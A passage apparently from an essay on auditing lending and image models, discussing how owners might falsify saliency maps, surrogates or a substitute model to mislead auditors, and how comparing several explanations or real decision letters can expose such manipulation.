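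Owners can fairly object that competitors could copy a published model and that applicants could game it, for example by briefly moving money into an account whose balance the model uses. Gaming is less of a problem if the model relies on facts that are hard to fake. Readable models also aren't available for every task. Banks have used simple scorecards for decades, but nobody can write a short list of rules that scores photographs of houses. Requiring a readable model therefore looks like the best option for loans and other decisions based on a table of facts, but it looks impractical for images.

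### Using several explanations together

An auditor could also ask for several explanations of the same model and look for contradictions. Some evidence suggests that this helps when the explanation methods belong to the same family, such as saliency maps. Baniecki and Biecek reproduce an experiment in which an attacker altered a photograph so that one kind of saliency map matched a target. An average of three other kinds changed much less, because the attacker had aimed at only one method. Similarly, models built to fool LIME didn't fool SHAP.

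The advantage shrinks if the attacker knows which methods the auditor will use. Anders and colleagues retrained a network to falsify three gradient-based maps at once, so an auditor would do better to combine methods that work in different ways, such as LRP and Grad-CAM. Heo and colleagues didn't report an attempt to falsify both at once.

None of the experiments described so far has an owner falsify a surrogate, a set of examples and a saliency map for the same model, so we can only reason about what would happen. Our lender's surrogate approves everyone who earns at least 40,000, but the lender wrote to applicant 7, who earns 45,000, that she needed 50,000. An auditor who has both the surrogate and the letter can see that they contradict each other. The lender would reply that no surrogate is perfect and that applicant 7 is one of the exceptions. This would be less convincing if the auditor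 found ten such letters, all addressed to women.

Explanations that nobody has manipulated also contradict each other, so a contradiction between two methods is a reason to look closer but only weak evidence of manipulation. It is stronger evidence if both explanations describe the same thing, such as the income at which the lender approves people. A saliency map of a house and a rule about income can't contradict each other, because they describe different models.

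Requiring more explanations makes more work for an owner that falsifies each one separately, but not for an owner that connects the auditor to a substitute model. If the substitute approves everyone who earns at least 40,000, its surrogate, sample of decisions and counterfactuals will all describe it accurately and agree with each other. A letter refusing a woman who earns 45,000 would then help the auditor more than any number of additional explanations, because the substitute would have approved her.
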